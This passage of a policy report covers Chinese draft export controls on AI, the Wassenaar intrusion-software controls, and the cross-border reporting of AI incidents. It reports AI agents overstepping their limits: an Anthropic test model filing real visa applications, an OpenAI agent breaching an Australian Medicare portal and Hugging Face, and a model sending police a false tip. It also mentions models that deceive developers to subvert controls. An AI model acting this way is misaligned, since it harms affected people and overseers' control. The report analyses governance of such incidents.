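|---|---|---|---|
| Lets London question the model over the internet | Probably not | No | Stated for commercial services; inferred for testing |
| Sends London a copy of the model | Probably | Yes, perhaps an automatic one | Stated for overseas deployment; inferred for testing |
| Describes a safeguard's failure in general terms | Probably not | Probably not | Inferred |
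| Sends a working method for making the model write malware | Uncertain | Possibly prohibited | Inferred |
| Publishes a joint paper with no listed technology in it | No | No | Inferred from the draft's limited scope |
| Shares unpublished details of how it built the model | Uncertain | Possibly | Inferred |

The spokesperson said the main question is whether restricted technology leaves China. Companies may therefore offer a restricted model to foreigners through apps, websites or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model), because the model stays in China and the foreigners see only its answers. Testing a model through an API seems to be allowed for the same reason, even if the model is unreleased and nobody pays for access.

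Researchers can use an API to test whether a model will answer dangerous questions, but they generally need a copy of the model to examine its internal workings for signs of deception. According to the spokesperson, the controls cover putting a restricted model on computers abroad, although an exporter can get an automatic licence where the risk is "relatively controllable", such as on a company's own cloud servers overseas. The Shanghai laboratory might therefore host the model on its own servers in Singapore and let the London researchers work on it there. A university group without foreign servers would have to argue that a computer in London is just as safe.

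The permission for APIs probably would not apply to a model trained on core data. It covers restricted models, but the draft classifies models as prohibited if they are trained on core data and then offered as a service.

A general warning such as "the model gives dangerous answers when the request is in verse" doesn't transfer, sell or license a model, and it doesn't obviously involve any listed technology. A more detailed warning carries more legal risk. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and would restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. If the Shanghai researchers had found a reliable way to make their model write malware that changes to avoid detection, a full description might come close to the prohibited item, but the London researchers might need that description to test their own model for the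 same weakness.

The ministry has good reason to control such methods, since attackers could use them. The draft could still allow defensive use by exempting reports sent to a developer or testing body to help fix a weakness. China's 2021 rule on reporting software flaws applies separately.

The announcement excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic publication, so the joint paper is safe to discuss once it is published. It is unclear from the wording how the exclusion applies before then, when coauthors may exchange drafts, code and results for months. These exchanges are not a problem if the paper concerns a general method for detecting deception, but they might be if the laboratory has to explain unpublished details of how it built a restricted model.

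Joint research may qualify for another automatic licence. The spokesperson promised one for exports needed for joint research and development "using overseas resources", and said approval would be almost immediate. This might cover a project that uses London's computers, but the spokesperson did not say whether a foreign coauthor's expertise alone counts as an overseas resource. Confirming that it does would resolve much of the doubt about joint papers.

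### What Chinese and Western researchers share

Safety researchers in China and the West have mostly communicated in public or at small meetings. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of conferences for leading scientists from both sides, began in Britain in October 2023 and later met in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao agreed on things no AI system should do, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. At the government level, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023, and American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva the following May.

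Shared testing has been harder to arrange than conferences, partly because at least one side has to let the other examine something it has not published. China was also not among the ten founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes that governments formed in 2024.

In a 2025 paper, a group led by Ben Bucknall and Saad Siddiqui considered whether joint AI safety projects between rivals might advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. They concluded that verification mechanisms and shared protocols were suitable areas for cooperation. Verification means checking that someone has kept a promise about AI, such as one not to train a model above a certain size. Both sides need to trust the method, so each has a reason to want the other to understand it. Testing a model for weapons knowledge would be much riskier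 by these criteria, because the results could help an attacker.

Joint papers list their authors' institutions, so they are relatively easy to count. Private discussions and informal tests usually leave no such record. If researchers kept publishing together but stopped sending each other unpublished results, a count of papers might not show the loss for years.

### Whether controls and contact can coexist

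Zilan Qian, who writes about AI policy, argues that Americans damage safety work with China when they call export controls a form of AI safety. In her experience, American researchers have told Chinese people about their work on export controls as if everyone would support it. A Chinese researcher who hears that "safety" includes keeping advanced chips away from China may become suspicious of other safety proposals.

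*Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to Qian, accepts many of her observations but disagrees with her conclusion. It traces the Americans' mistake to the argument that everyone should support export controls because everyone wants to avoid catastrophe, spreading powerful AI makes catastrophe more likely, and the controls slow its spread. This argument ignores who gets to keep the technology. People can agree that fewer governments should control powerful AI without agreeing that the United States should be one of them.

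The reply argues that controls and contact can both continue, partly because different organisations handle them. Governments and policy institutes such as RAND work on controls, while groups such as METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, talk to researchers and companies. Chinese researchers who distrust the first group may still trust the second. The post notes that some work on safety frameworks, in which companies set out how they will manage dangerous abilities, succeeded while American controls were in force. It also argues that Chinese companies have their own reasons to avoid a catastrophe and can take some safety measures without Western help.

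*Export Controls Are AI Safety* supports combining export controls with cooperation on safety, and compares AI with nuclear technology. Governments can try to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and still cooperate on the safety of power stations and waste. Although the paper defends controls, it acknowledges that they hamper contact to some extent, and that blocking Chinese development of advanced models hampers it unnecessarily. It suggests restricting chip sales while letting Chinese companies rent computing power from abroad, with checks for dangerous uses.

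The success with safety frameworks shows that some contact continued under the controls, but not how much more there would have been without them. Neither Qian nor her critic gives any counts, and both argue mainly about chips. A ban on selling a chip to Beijing does not make it illegal to discuss a safety framework there, but controls on models and technical information can apply to the discussion itself, or at least to the unpublished results that make it useful. Companies write safety frameworks for publication, so the frameworks are easy to discuss under either kind of control. The success with them is therefore weaker evidence about sharing an unreleased model.

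Aghion and colleagues found that Chinese researchers in other sciences kept their long-standing American coauthors after 2018 but formed fewer new partnerships. If AI safety follows the same pattern, well-known scientists could keep meeting while younger researchers stop approaching foreign colleagues.

Early reactions to China's draft differ as well. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes analysts who expected no obstacle to technological exchange because companies could still export restricted technology by following the rules. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times opinion column by Catherine Thorbecke, describes anxiety that Beijing might cut off the Chinese models that foreign start-ups and research institutions depend on. Thorbecke thinks China is not doing so now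 but is making clear that it can.

That anxiety is about both what the draft means and what China might do next. Safety researchers use open Chinese models because they can download them and study their internal workings. The draft would not affect models already released, but a new release of a restricted model would need an automatic licence. A research group planning several years of work might choose an American or European model instead, even if it understood the draft perfectly. A record of promptly approved releases might reassure such a group, but better definitions would do little to help.

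### When both countries' rules apply

A project shared between Shanghai and San Francisco has to comply with both countries' export rules. Suppose a Shanghai laboratory sends its unreleased model to researchers in San Francisco, who find and fix a weakness in its safeguards, then send the improved model back with their test results. The first transfer is an export from China, and the second is an export from the United States. The second may need a US licence, because US export rules generally cover unpublished software and technology in the United States, wherever they came from.

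The same exchange can therefore require checks in both countries. The Shanghai laboratory may have to give the Chinese government the Americans' names and the purpose of the project. The Americans have to screen the laboratory against US lists and consider whether the deemed-export rules apply to their foreign colleagues. If they have federal funding, their university may apply further research-security checks.

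The US fundamental research exclusion can cover results before publication, whereas the Chinese exclusion applies to technology that is already public. Researchers in San Francisco might therefore be free to share an unpublished result abroad, while researchers in Shanghai would still need to check a similar one.

Two moderately strict rules can together have a severe effect. Suppose the project needs to exchange the model, the test questions, the results and the repaired model. A Chinese lawyer blocks only the model, and an American lawyer blocks only the repaired model. Each lawyer allows three of the four exchanges, but the project keeps only two. Even those two could become useless, because the Americans may have nothing to test without the model.

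The researchers could avoid most of these problems by working only on models and data that are already public. Much good safety research does this, but it would not help them find a fault in time for the developer to fix it before releasing the model for download.

The Chinese researchers may also face pressure at home over where they publish, as they did during the NeurIPS boycott. Clarification from one government would resolve only part of the legal uncertainty. If the Chinese government confirmed that the laboratory could send its model to foreign safety testers under an automatic licence, the Americans would still need to find out whether they could send the repaired version back under US law.

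## Reporting security flaws and AI incidents across borders

Security researchers faced a problem like the Shanghai laboratory's. In December 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some forty states on export controls for arms and for technology with both civilian and military uses, added items connected with "intrusion software" to its common list. Its members then began writing the new controls into their own laws. Researchers who find flaws in foreign companies' software feared they would need a licence to warn those companies.

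### Why a warning looked like an export

The negotiators wanted to stop sales of spyware to repressive governments. People involved in the talks told Just Security that they had in mind products such as FinFisher, which its maker marketed to secret police. They said they did not mean to control exploits, which are working methods for breaking into a system through a flaw, because researchers often use these legitimately.

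To meet the agreed definition, software must avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and it must also take data, change data or make a program run an outsider's instructions. The negotiators did not control this software, so researchers could still send each other malware samples. They did control the systems that create, operate or deliver it, and the technology for developing it.

The control on technology caused most of the problems. Suppose a researcher in Paris finds a flaw in a South Korean company's phone. To convince the company that the flaw is serious, she explains how to write a program that gets past the phone's protections and runs her own instructions. Her explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, and emailing it to Seoul is an export, so the wording seemed to require a licence to tell the manufacturer first. She could post the same explanation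 on a public website without a licence, even though attackers could read it there, because the Wassenaar controls exempt published information.

The members eventually fixed this particular problem, in December 2017:

| Action | Under the 2013 wording | After December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing full details of a flaw | No licence | No licence |
| Privately explaining an exploit to the foreign manufacturer | Apparently a licence | No licence |
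| Exchanging details of an attack with the foreign team handling it | Apparently a licence | No licence |
| Teaching the method to foreigners in a private course | Apparently a licence | Apparently a licence |
| Selling a system for running spyware | Licence | Licence |

Security companies objected too. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that Symantec and FireEye thought the definition covered legitimate security products, some of which also "hook" into a system to modify its code. Katie Moussouris, who later criticised the order against Anthropic, told the Internet Governance Project that the definition covered the basic components of all research on software flaws.

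### The American draft and HP's withdrawal

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its own draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, on 20 May 2015. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items*, explains that the draft would have required a licence for every destination except Canada and narrowed the exceptions. Lawfare adds that the draft contained no exception for security research.

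The department received nearly 300 comments on the draft rule. Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* describes commenters who imagined a researcher finding a flaw in a foreign company's product and being unable to tell the company at once. The commenters were predicting the effects of a rule that was not yet in force, and they wanted to stop it. They succeeded when the department shelved the draft. In 2016 the US government went back to the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate the text.

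The best-documented withdrawal happened in Japan, which had already adopted the controls. HP owned the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to manufacturers to fix. HP also sponsored Pwn2Own, a series of contests that award researchers prizes for breaking into popular devices. In September 2015, Ruiu, the organiser of the November contest in Tokyo, announced that HP and its lawyers were worried about the Japanese rules and that HP would not take part (Ruiu, 2015, *PWN2OWN Mobile first casualty of Wassenaar*). He kept the contest going and asked other companies for prize money.

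HP blamed its withdrawal on the complexity of getting "real-time import/export licenses", according to SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*. Winners at such a contest hand over their exploits on the spot, and the manufacturers need them soon afterwards. If each handover needs a licence, even a week's wait is too long. SC Media also says that HP reportedly spent more than $1 million researching the Wassenaar changes before deciding the risk was too high.

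A company that has spent that much on legal advice probably hasn't just misread the rule. Its lawyers either concluded that Japan did require licences, in which case HP was obeying a strict law, or still could not tell. HP's statement fits both explanations. Threatpost notes that HP had sponsored the Vancouver contest that spring, although Canada also belongs to Wassenaar. The wording all members shared therefore cannot have been the whole reason, and differences in how each country ran its licensing system must also have mattered.

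Other accounts of withdrawal offer weaker evidence. The security blog RCE Security describes a student who withheld part of his dissertation because the definitions were unclear. The exemption for published information should have protected him if he had published everything openly, so he may have been overcomplying. The Internet Governance Project reports that VUPEN, a French company, thought the controls applied to its products and research and said it would exclude some countries. But VUPEN sold exploits to governments, and many supporters of the controls would have welcomed fewer such sales.

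### What happened after the 2017 amendment

In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the controls on technology (Grooten, 2017, *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*). The first exemption lets researchers report a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, and analyse it with them. The second lets people exchange the information they need to deal with an attack. Neither exemption covers a researcher discussing an unfixed flaw with a foreign colleague who has no part in fixing it.

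The United States did not adopt the controls until October 2021. The Commerce Department included both exemptions and added a licence exception that lets people send most of the remaining cybersecurity items to most countries without applying for a licence. The conditions are tighter for government users in countries such as China and Russia. Microsoft objected that researchers would have to check whether a foreign contact worked for a government before talking to them. The department kept the condition, so researchers still had to do some checking after the rules were clarified.

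The Tokyo contest returned before the amendment, so its return is not evidence that the amendment worked. On 31 October 2017, *Welcome to Mobile Pwn2Own 2017* (Childs, 2017) described six groups of contestants in Tokyo competing for more than $500,000. By then the Zero Day Initiative belonged to Trend Micro, as the contact address in *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo* (Zero Day Initiative) shows. Trend Micro has its headquarters in Tokyo and presumably found Japanese export licensing less daunting than HP did, so the change of owner seems to have helped this contest more than the amendment did.

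Nobody seems to have counted how many flaw reports crossed borders before 2013, between 2013 and 2017, and afterwards. American researchers never had to work under the 2015 draft, so they had no legal reason to report fewer flaws. The controls did apply in Europe and Japan, where the amendment removed a plausible reading that made private warnings illegal. This improved the law, but how much sharing it restored is unknown. Complaints also continued. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement* called the wording broad and potentially harmful even after earlier changes, and *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) still found many difficult problems in using export controls on offensive security tools.

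### China's 2021 rule on software flaws

Under Chinese regulations in force since 1 September 2021, a company that learns of a software flaw in its own product must tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The regulations also bar anyone from sharing details of an unpublished flaw with a foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai may therefore warn Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, but may not discuss it with a colleague in London until it is public.

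The duty to report was less clear than the exemption for makers. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used in a vast number of other programs. Alibaba told the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j, as the regulations allow. In December the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly. Alibaba didn't make Log4j, and it is debatable whether the two-day deadline covers flaws in other people's software. After the suspension, a cautious Chinese company would probably report to the ministry whether or not it thought it had to.

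Studies of the regulations have focused on what the Chinese state does with the reports. Microsoft suggested in its *Digital Defense Report 2022* that Chinese state hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws probably reflected the new duty to report them. That inference is reasonable, but the hackers may have found or bought the flaws elsewhere. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Cary and Del Rosso traced how reports to the ministry can reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

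These findings provide little evidence about whether Chinese researchers stopped warning foreign companies. Any drop in warnings would also be hard to attribute to the 2021 regulations, because researchers in China were already under pressure from both the Chinese and US governments. Chinese teams stopped going to Pwn2Own in 2018, after their government discouraged researchers from competing abroad, and the United States put Qihoo 360, one of China's main security companies, on the Entity List in 2020.

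### Who must report an AI incident

The person who finds a software flaw usually didn't make the software and has little to hide. After an AI incident, the developer is often the only party that knows what happened, and it may also have to pay for it. Legislators have therefore required disclosure as well as permitting it. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides for a workshop at the US standards agency, distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated authority.

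| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 | US task force, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models | AI developers |
| What | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights duties | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving death or injury | Security incidents involving their models |
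| To whom | The authority in the member state where it happened | California's Office of Emergency Services | Federal officials, through a system still in design |
| How fast | At most 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Immediately |
| Penalty | Fines | Fines | Not stated |

The EU separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office without undue delay. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which excludes the United States and China, found only three provisions that state both a reporting deadline and a penalty for missing it, two of them from the EU.

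The European and Californian laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that a developer may see its model help a user towards a chemical weapon without ever learning whether the user built one, because any harm would happen outside the developer's systems. SB 53 has one exception, for a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), that clause determines whether the developer has to report anything before someone gets hurt. New York's RAISE Act has adopted California's definition.

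The federal requirement is much broader and much less precise. In early October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's real website after the practice version failed to load. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that all AI companies must notify the government and repair the damage. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that the task force called this a national security obligation but named no penalties. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that its leaders warned a week later that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but discussed no new laws or rules at their first formal meeting.

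The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA supplied some of the missing detail in a voluntary guide, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. The visa applications fit that definition well. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the definition applies whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed, and that the agencies also want to hear about near misses. But a company cannot assume that the mandatory duty covers the same incidents as the guide, since the task force is also interested in hacks and jailbreaks, which the definition leaves out.

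If a California developer's model breaks into a foreign government's computers, none of the three duties requires the developer to tell that government unless it is in the EU and the incident meets the EU's conditions. The voluntary practices do include coordinating with affected parties.

### The breach of the Australian Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

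| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| The breach happens; OpenAI's security team records it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The prime minister's office and national cyber and AI safety officials find out | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

The longest delay came before OpenAI knew there was anything to report. Its staff found the breach only in a review of billions of past agent runs, which they began after OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Better monitoring would have shortened this delay, but a duty to report would not have, because the deadlines in both the EU and California run from when the developer learns of an incident. Anthropic had a similar problem within the United States. One of its models sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July, and Hoefer reports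 that the company detected it only in late September.

OpenAI said the second delay happened because it needed time to investigate and wanted to give the Australian government a full account, according to Smalley and Greig (2026) in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. It later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI may have had other motives that it did not mention, such as embarrassment, but nothing in this account suggests that an unclear rule or fear of export law delayed the email.

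A clear deadline could still have helped. If a 15-day limit like the one in California's SB 53 had covered the breach, OpenAI's report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before it wrote. But SB 53 itself would probably not have applied, since nobody died or was injured, and Article 73 does not apply to an incident in Australia. OpenAI used its own criterion for what to disclose, and decided that a fourth Australian case, involving a health statistics institute, did not meet it because the agent's activity "seemed consistent with public access".

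The last nine days of delay occurred in Australia. OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 a.m. to Services Australia's inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check on Friday afternoon. They began checking on Monday whether the flaw was real, and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had relied on a generic inbox, and told reporters the situation was "obviously unacceptable" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*). His complaint was reasonable, but a company in San Francisco may not know whom else to write to. A published contact for AI incidents, with someone on duty at night, would have cost little and might have saved most of those nine days.

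Civil aviation has long had a system for notifying the right authorities abroad. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international air travel, the country where an accident happens must promptly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built. Each country names an authority to receive these notices. With an equivalent for AI, OpenAI or the US government would have known which office in Canberra to contact.

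### A channel between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, included dialogue with China among his priorities for the White House task force (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

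Neither government appears to have published which incidents the channel covers, which offices run it or how quickly they must answer. Each government's willingness to answer matters as much as the wording of the channel's rules. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart on an existing line between the two countries.

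The channel also carries only what each government already knows. Suppose a Chinese laboratory discovers its model has broken into an American hospital's network. It would have to tell a ministry in Beijing, which would decide whether to tell Washington. The laboratory could write to the hospital directly, but an account detailed enough to help might describe how the model wrote its malicious code, and the draft controls in Announcement No. 48 could treat that description as a prohibited export. A sentence allowing companies to send such details through the official channel would remove that doubt. An American company would need the same assurance about US export controls.

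Private channels don't yet fill the gap. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under which companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. It is unclear how the companies use the agreement in practice, and all those named are American. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes testing official channels by whether authorities have published records of specific incidents they received or handled. A few such records, with sensitive details removed, would show that the American and Chinese officials use their channel.

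### Silence under a ban, floods under a duty

A vague ban on sharing makes people keep quiet, which is in effect what happened when HP's lawyers kept the company out of Tokyo. A vague duty to report can instead lead a developer to report everything, if it does not know which events it must report and failing to report is expensive.

The fear of fines that led banks to drop lawful customers also led them to send governments reports of payments that might involve money laundering. The economist Előd Takáts modeled this in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, a bank knows more about a payment than the government does but cannot be sure whether it is criminal. As the fine for failing to report rises, the bank reports payments that are less and less suspicious. The government then cannot pick out the ones that matter, and a very high fine can leave it knowing less than a moderate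 one would. Takáts found American evidence consistent with the model, and suggested lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

The reasoning carries over to AI in a simple form. Let *q* be the chance that an authority would later decide that a developer should have reported an event, *L* the penalty for not reporting it, and *r* the cost of making a report. The developer reports the event when *qL* is greater than *r*, or:

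*q* > *r*/*L*

In an invented example, a developer notices 1,000 odd events in a year. Ten of them have a 60% chance of being reportable, 90 have a 10% chance and 900 have a 2% chance, so about 33 are reportable. Each report costs $10,000 to prepare. The agency has time to read 100 reports and cannot tell which are serious without reading them.

| Penalty for not reporting | Developer reports events with a chance above | Reports | Reportable incidents the agency finds |
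|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 20% | 10 | 6 |
| $200,000 | 5% | 100 | 15 |
| $1,000,000 | 1% | 1,000 | About 3 |

The largest penalty produces the most reports and the fewest discoveries. If the definition were clear enough for the developer to recognise the 33 reportable events, the developer would report only those, whichever of the three penalties applied, and the agency could read every report. Better sorting would also help, and AI may make sorting less work than it was for the officials Takáts had in mind.

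There is no public evidence so far that AI developers have flooded any agency with reports. The October 2026 requirement could lead to this, since it requires immediate notice of loosely defined incidents and threatens unspecified consequences. But it is only weeks old, and there are few companies to send reports.

Developers also have reasons to stay silent about the worst cases. Hoefer notes that a candid report shows what failed, what the engineers knew and when, which would be very useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. In the formula, this raises *r*, especially for incidents that reveal the most serious mistakes. A developer might therefore send hundreds of reports about trivial events while its lawyers argue over whether to report a serious one.

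US officials seem to have noticed this. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports, citing an unnamed administration official, that on 12 November 2026 members of the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months and possibly longer. They said that older standards for taking action over cyber incidents might discourage the sharing of important information. A month earlier, the same task force had been threatening companies that reported late. The two messages are compatible if the government means to punish companies for staying silent but not for what they admit. But the November advice was not a published rule, and it does not bind private plaintiffs, state prosecutors or foreign governments. OpenAI could not have relied on it when deciding what to tell Australia.

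### How aviation protects people who report

Airline pilots had the same reasons to stay silent. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misread the procedure and nearly hit a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and crashed into it, killing all 92 people on board. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, was meant to get such warnings to everyone.

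The main feature of the US Aviation Safety Reporting System is that pilots report to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before passing on the lesson. The FAA also offers a safe harbour with conditions a pilot can check in a few minutes. If it learns of a violation by another route, it will not penalise a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days, provided the violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident, and the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years.

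*AI Incident Reporting*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the system has been credited with drastically reducing the death rate in American aviation. Some of that reduction may be due to ground-proximity alarms, which the government ordered airlines to install in the mid-1970s. The system more directly shows that people will keep voluntarily reporting their own mistakes when doing so is safe.

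Confidential reporting can exist alongside a legal duty to report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes the EU's 2014 regulation on aviation incidents, which combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, requires the removal of identifying details, and protects people who make honest mistakes. The paper suggests a similar approach for Article 73 of the AI Act.

Anonymity would be harder to provide for AI companies than for pilots. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier AI developers, so an account of an unusual failure in a very capable model might identify its owner even after an official had edited it carefully. Reporting would therefore have to rely more on protection from penalties. That protection would have to hold in more than one country, because a developer that admits to a breach in Canberra, relying on an American promise, may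 still have to answer to an Australian court.

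## Which rule designs reduce overcompliance

Clearer rules could reduce overcompliance, but there are good reasons to leave some rules vague, as Verdier explains for sanctions. Most regulators deal with companies that cut corners, whereas sanctions officials also face evaders backed by the money and intelligence services of states such as Russia and North Korea. If a rule states exactly what it forbids, those evaders can design a scheme just outside it. A vaguer rule lets officials act against schemes they did not foresee.

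Making rules clear also costs money, because officials have to imagine cases, write guidance and answer questions. When a deal is valuable enough, the companies can pay for legal advice and go ahead, so officials may reasonably decide that saving smaller deals isn't worth the staff time. Verdier therefore doesn't accept that widespread overcompliance proves a rule is too vague. He adds that agencies may also be responding to the wishes of lawyers and consultants, who get work from vague rules.

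Economists have another argument for vagueness. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, start from the fact that a rule-maker rarely knows how much care each person can reasonably take. Suppose a law requires everyone who holds dangerous test results to take the same ten security measures. A large company could easily take fifteen but has no legal reason to, while a three-person university group may struggle with six.

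If the law instead requires "reasonable" precautions, each extra measure slightly lowers the chance of being found at fault. Each organisation keeps adding measures until the next one would cost more than it saves, so the large company takes more. People also judge what is reasonable partly from their own situation, so a company that finds security cheap will tend to assume the law expects a lot of security. Precautions taken under a vague standard therefore reflect knowledge that the rule-maker doesn't have.

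Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci acknowledge that this can go wrong. Under a ban on "abnormally dangerous" activity, people who do dangerous things every day may think their own work is normal. A bigger problem for safety work is that their model covers only how carefully people do something, not how much of it they do. They expect the result to hold in a fuller model, but a laboratory that doesn't know which precautions are reasonable can protect itself completely by sending nothing abroad.

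### Why the defence is weaker for safety work

Verdier makes an exception for harm to innocent third parties because he argues that companies and officials both give it too little weight. He therefore supports making humanitarian payments easier. The same reasoning applies to sharing a test result that would help a foreign institute find a flaw. The company that sends the result gains little, so nobody pays for the legal advice that would save an equally valuable commercial deal. Officials are also more likely to be blamed for allowing an exchange that later leaks than for being so cautious that a tester misses a flaw.

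*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine policy areas, using factors such as whether harm crosses borders, and finds strong benefits from international governance of model evaluations and incident monitoring. This finding supports the idea that much of the benefit goes to people abroad, though the paper doesn't estimate the value of any particular exchange.

The risk of helping evaders is a good reason not to define a prohibition too precisely, but a much weaker reason not to define an exemption precisely. If the US government promised not to penalise anyone for sending test results to Britain's AISI, a smuggler would learn little of use. The government can therefore keep the prohibition broad while defining the exemption precisely.

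### Matching the remedy to the cause

Each of Verdier's causes of overcompliance calls for a different remedy.

| Cause | Remedy | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear law | Clearer definitions and binding advance rulings | Officials approve only the safest requests |
| Fear of enforcement | Carve-outs, general licences and reliance standards | Another agency can still punish |
| Expected tightening | Notice periods | Evaders use the time to act |
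| Overlapping jurisdictions | Mutual recognition | Important countries stay out |
| Compliance cost | Funding or fast review | Sharing still earns the company nothing |
| Reputation | Public support from the government | Critics object anyway |

An advance ruling is an agency's written answer, before anyone acts, on whether a particular project is lawful. It could resolve a laboratory's doubt, but Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* describes regulators who approve only requests that clear the legal limit by a wide margin. Such regulators would refuse a lawful project close to the limit, which might leave the laboratory worse off than if it had never asked. Baker and Raskolnikov's evidence comes from conversations with lawyers and former officials, and they admit the practice is hard to prove. A government could guard against it by requiring the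 agency to approve anything lawful, answer by a deadline and explain each refusal in writing.

Assurances also have to bind the authorities that can impose penalties. After the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the US State Department encouraged European banks to resume lawful business there. HSBC's chief legal officer, Stuart Levey, publicly declined, partly because there was no assurance about how regulators and prosecutors would later view that business. Carve-outs such as Resolution 2664 and the 2017 exemption for reporting software flaws are stronger because they are part of the rules.

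Withdrawing a rule informally leaves a similar gap. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation on advanced chip exports, which it had never enforced. It formally removed the rule 18 months later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Until then, a cautious lawyer would still have found the rule in the regulations.

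The new rule took effect on 19 November, the day it was published, and the public has 60 days from then to comment. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Advance notice might have let buyers stock up on chips. Stockpiling is less of a danger with most test results, so a notice period for safety work would carry less risk for the government.

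Mutual recognition would let the US accept a foreign tester that the UK had already vetted, and vice versa. Where the cost of compliance is the problem, a government could pay for a shared legal office that checks proposed exchanges for universities, much as Verdier suggests subsidising checks on humanitarian payments.

### The penalty for a slight breach

A government can also reduce overcompliance without changing a word of the rule. Calfee and Craswell show that much depends on the penalty for going only just over the limit. Call this starting penalty *D*, and suppose the rest of the penalty grows with the extra harm done. With their earlier notation, the value of *D* that leads people to the socially best level of activity, *x*\*, is:

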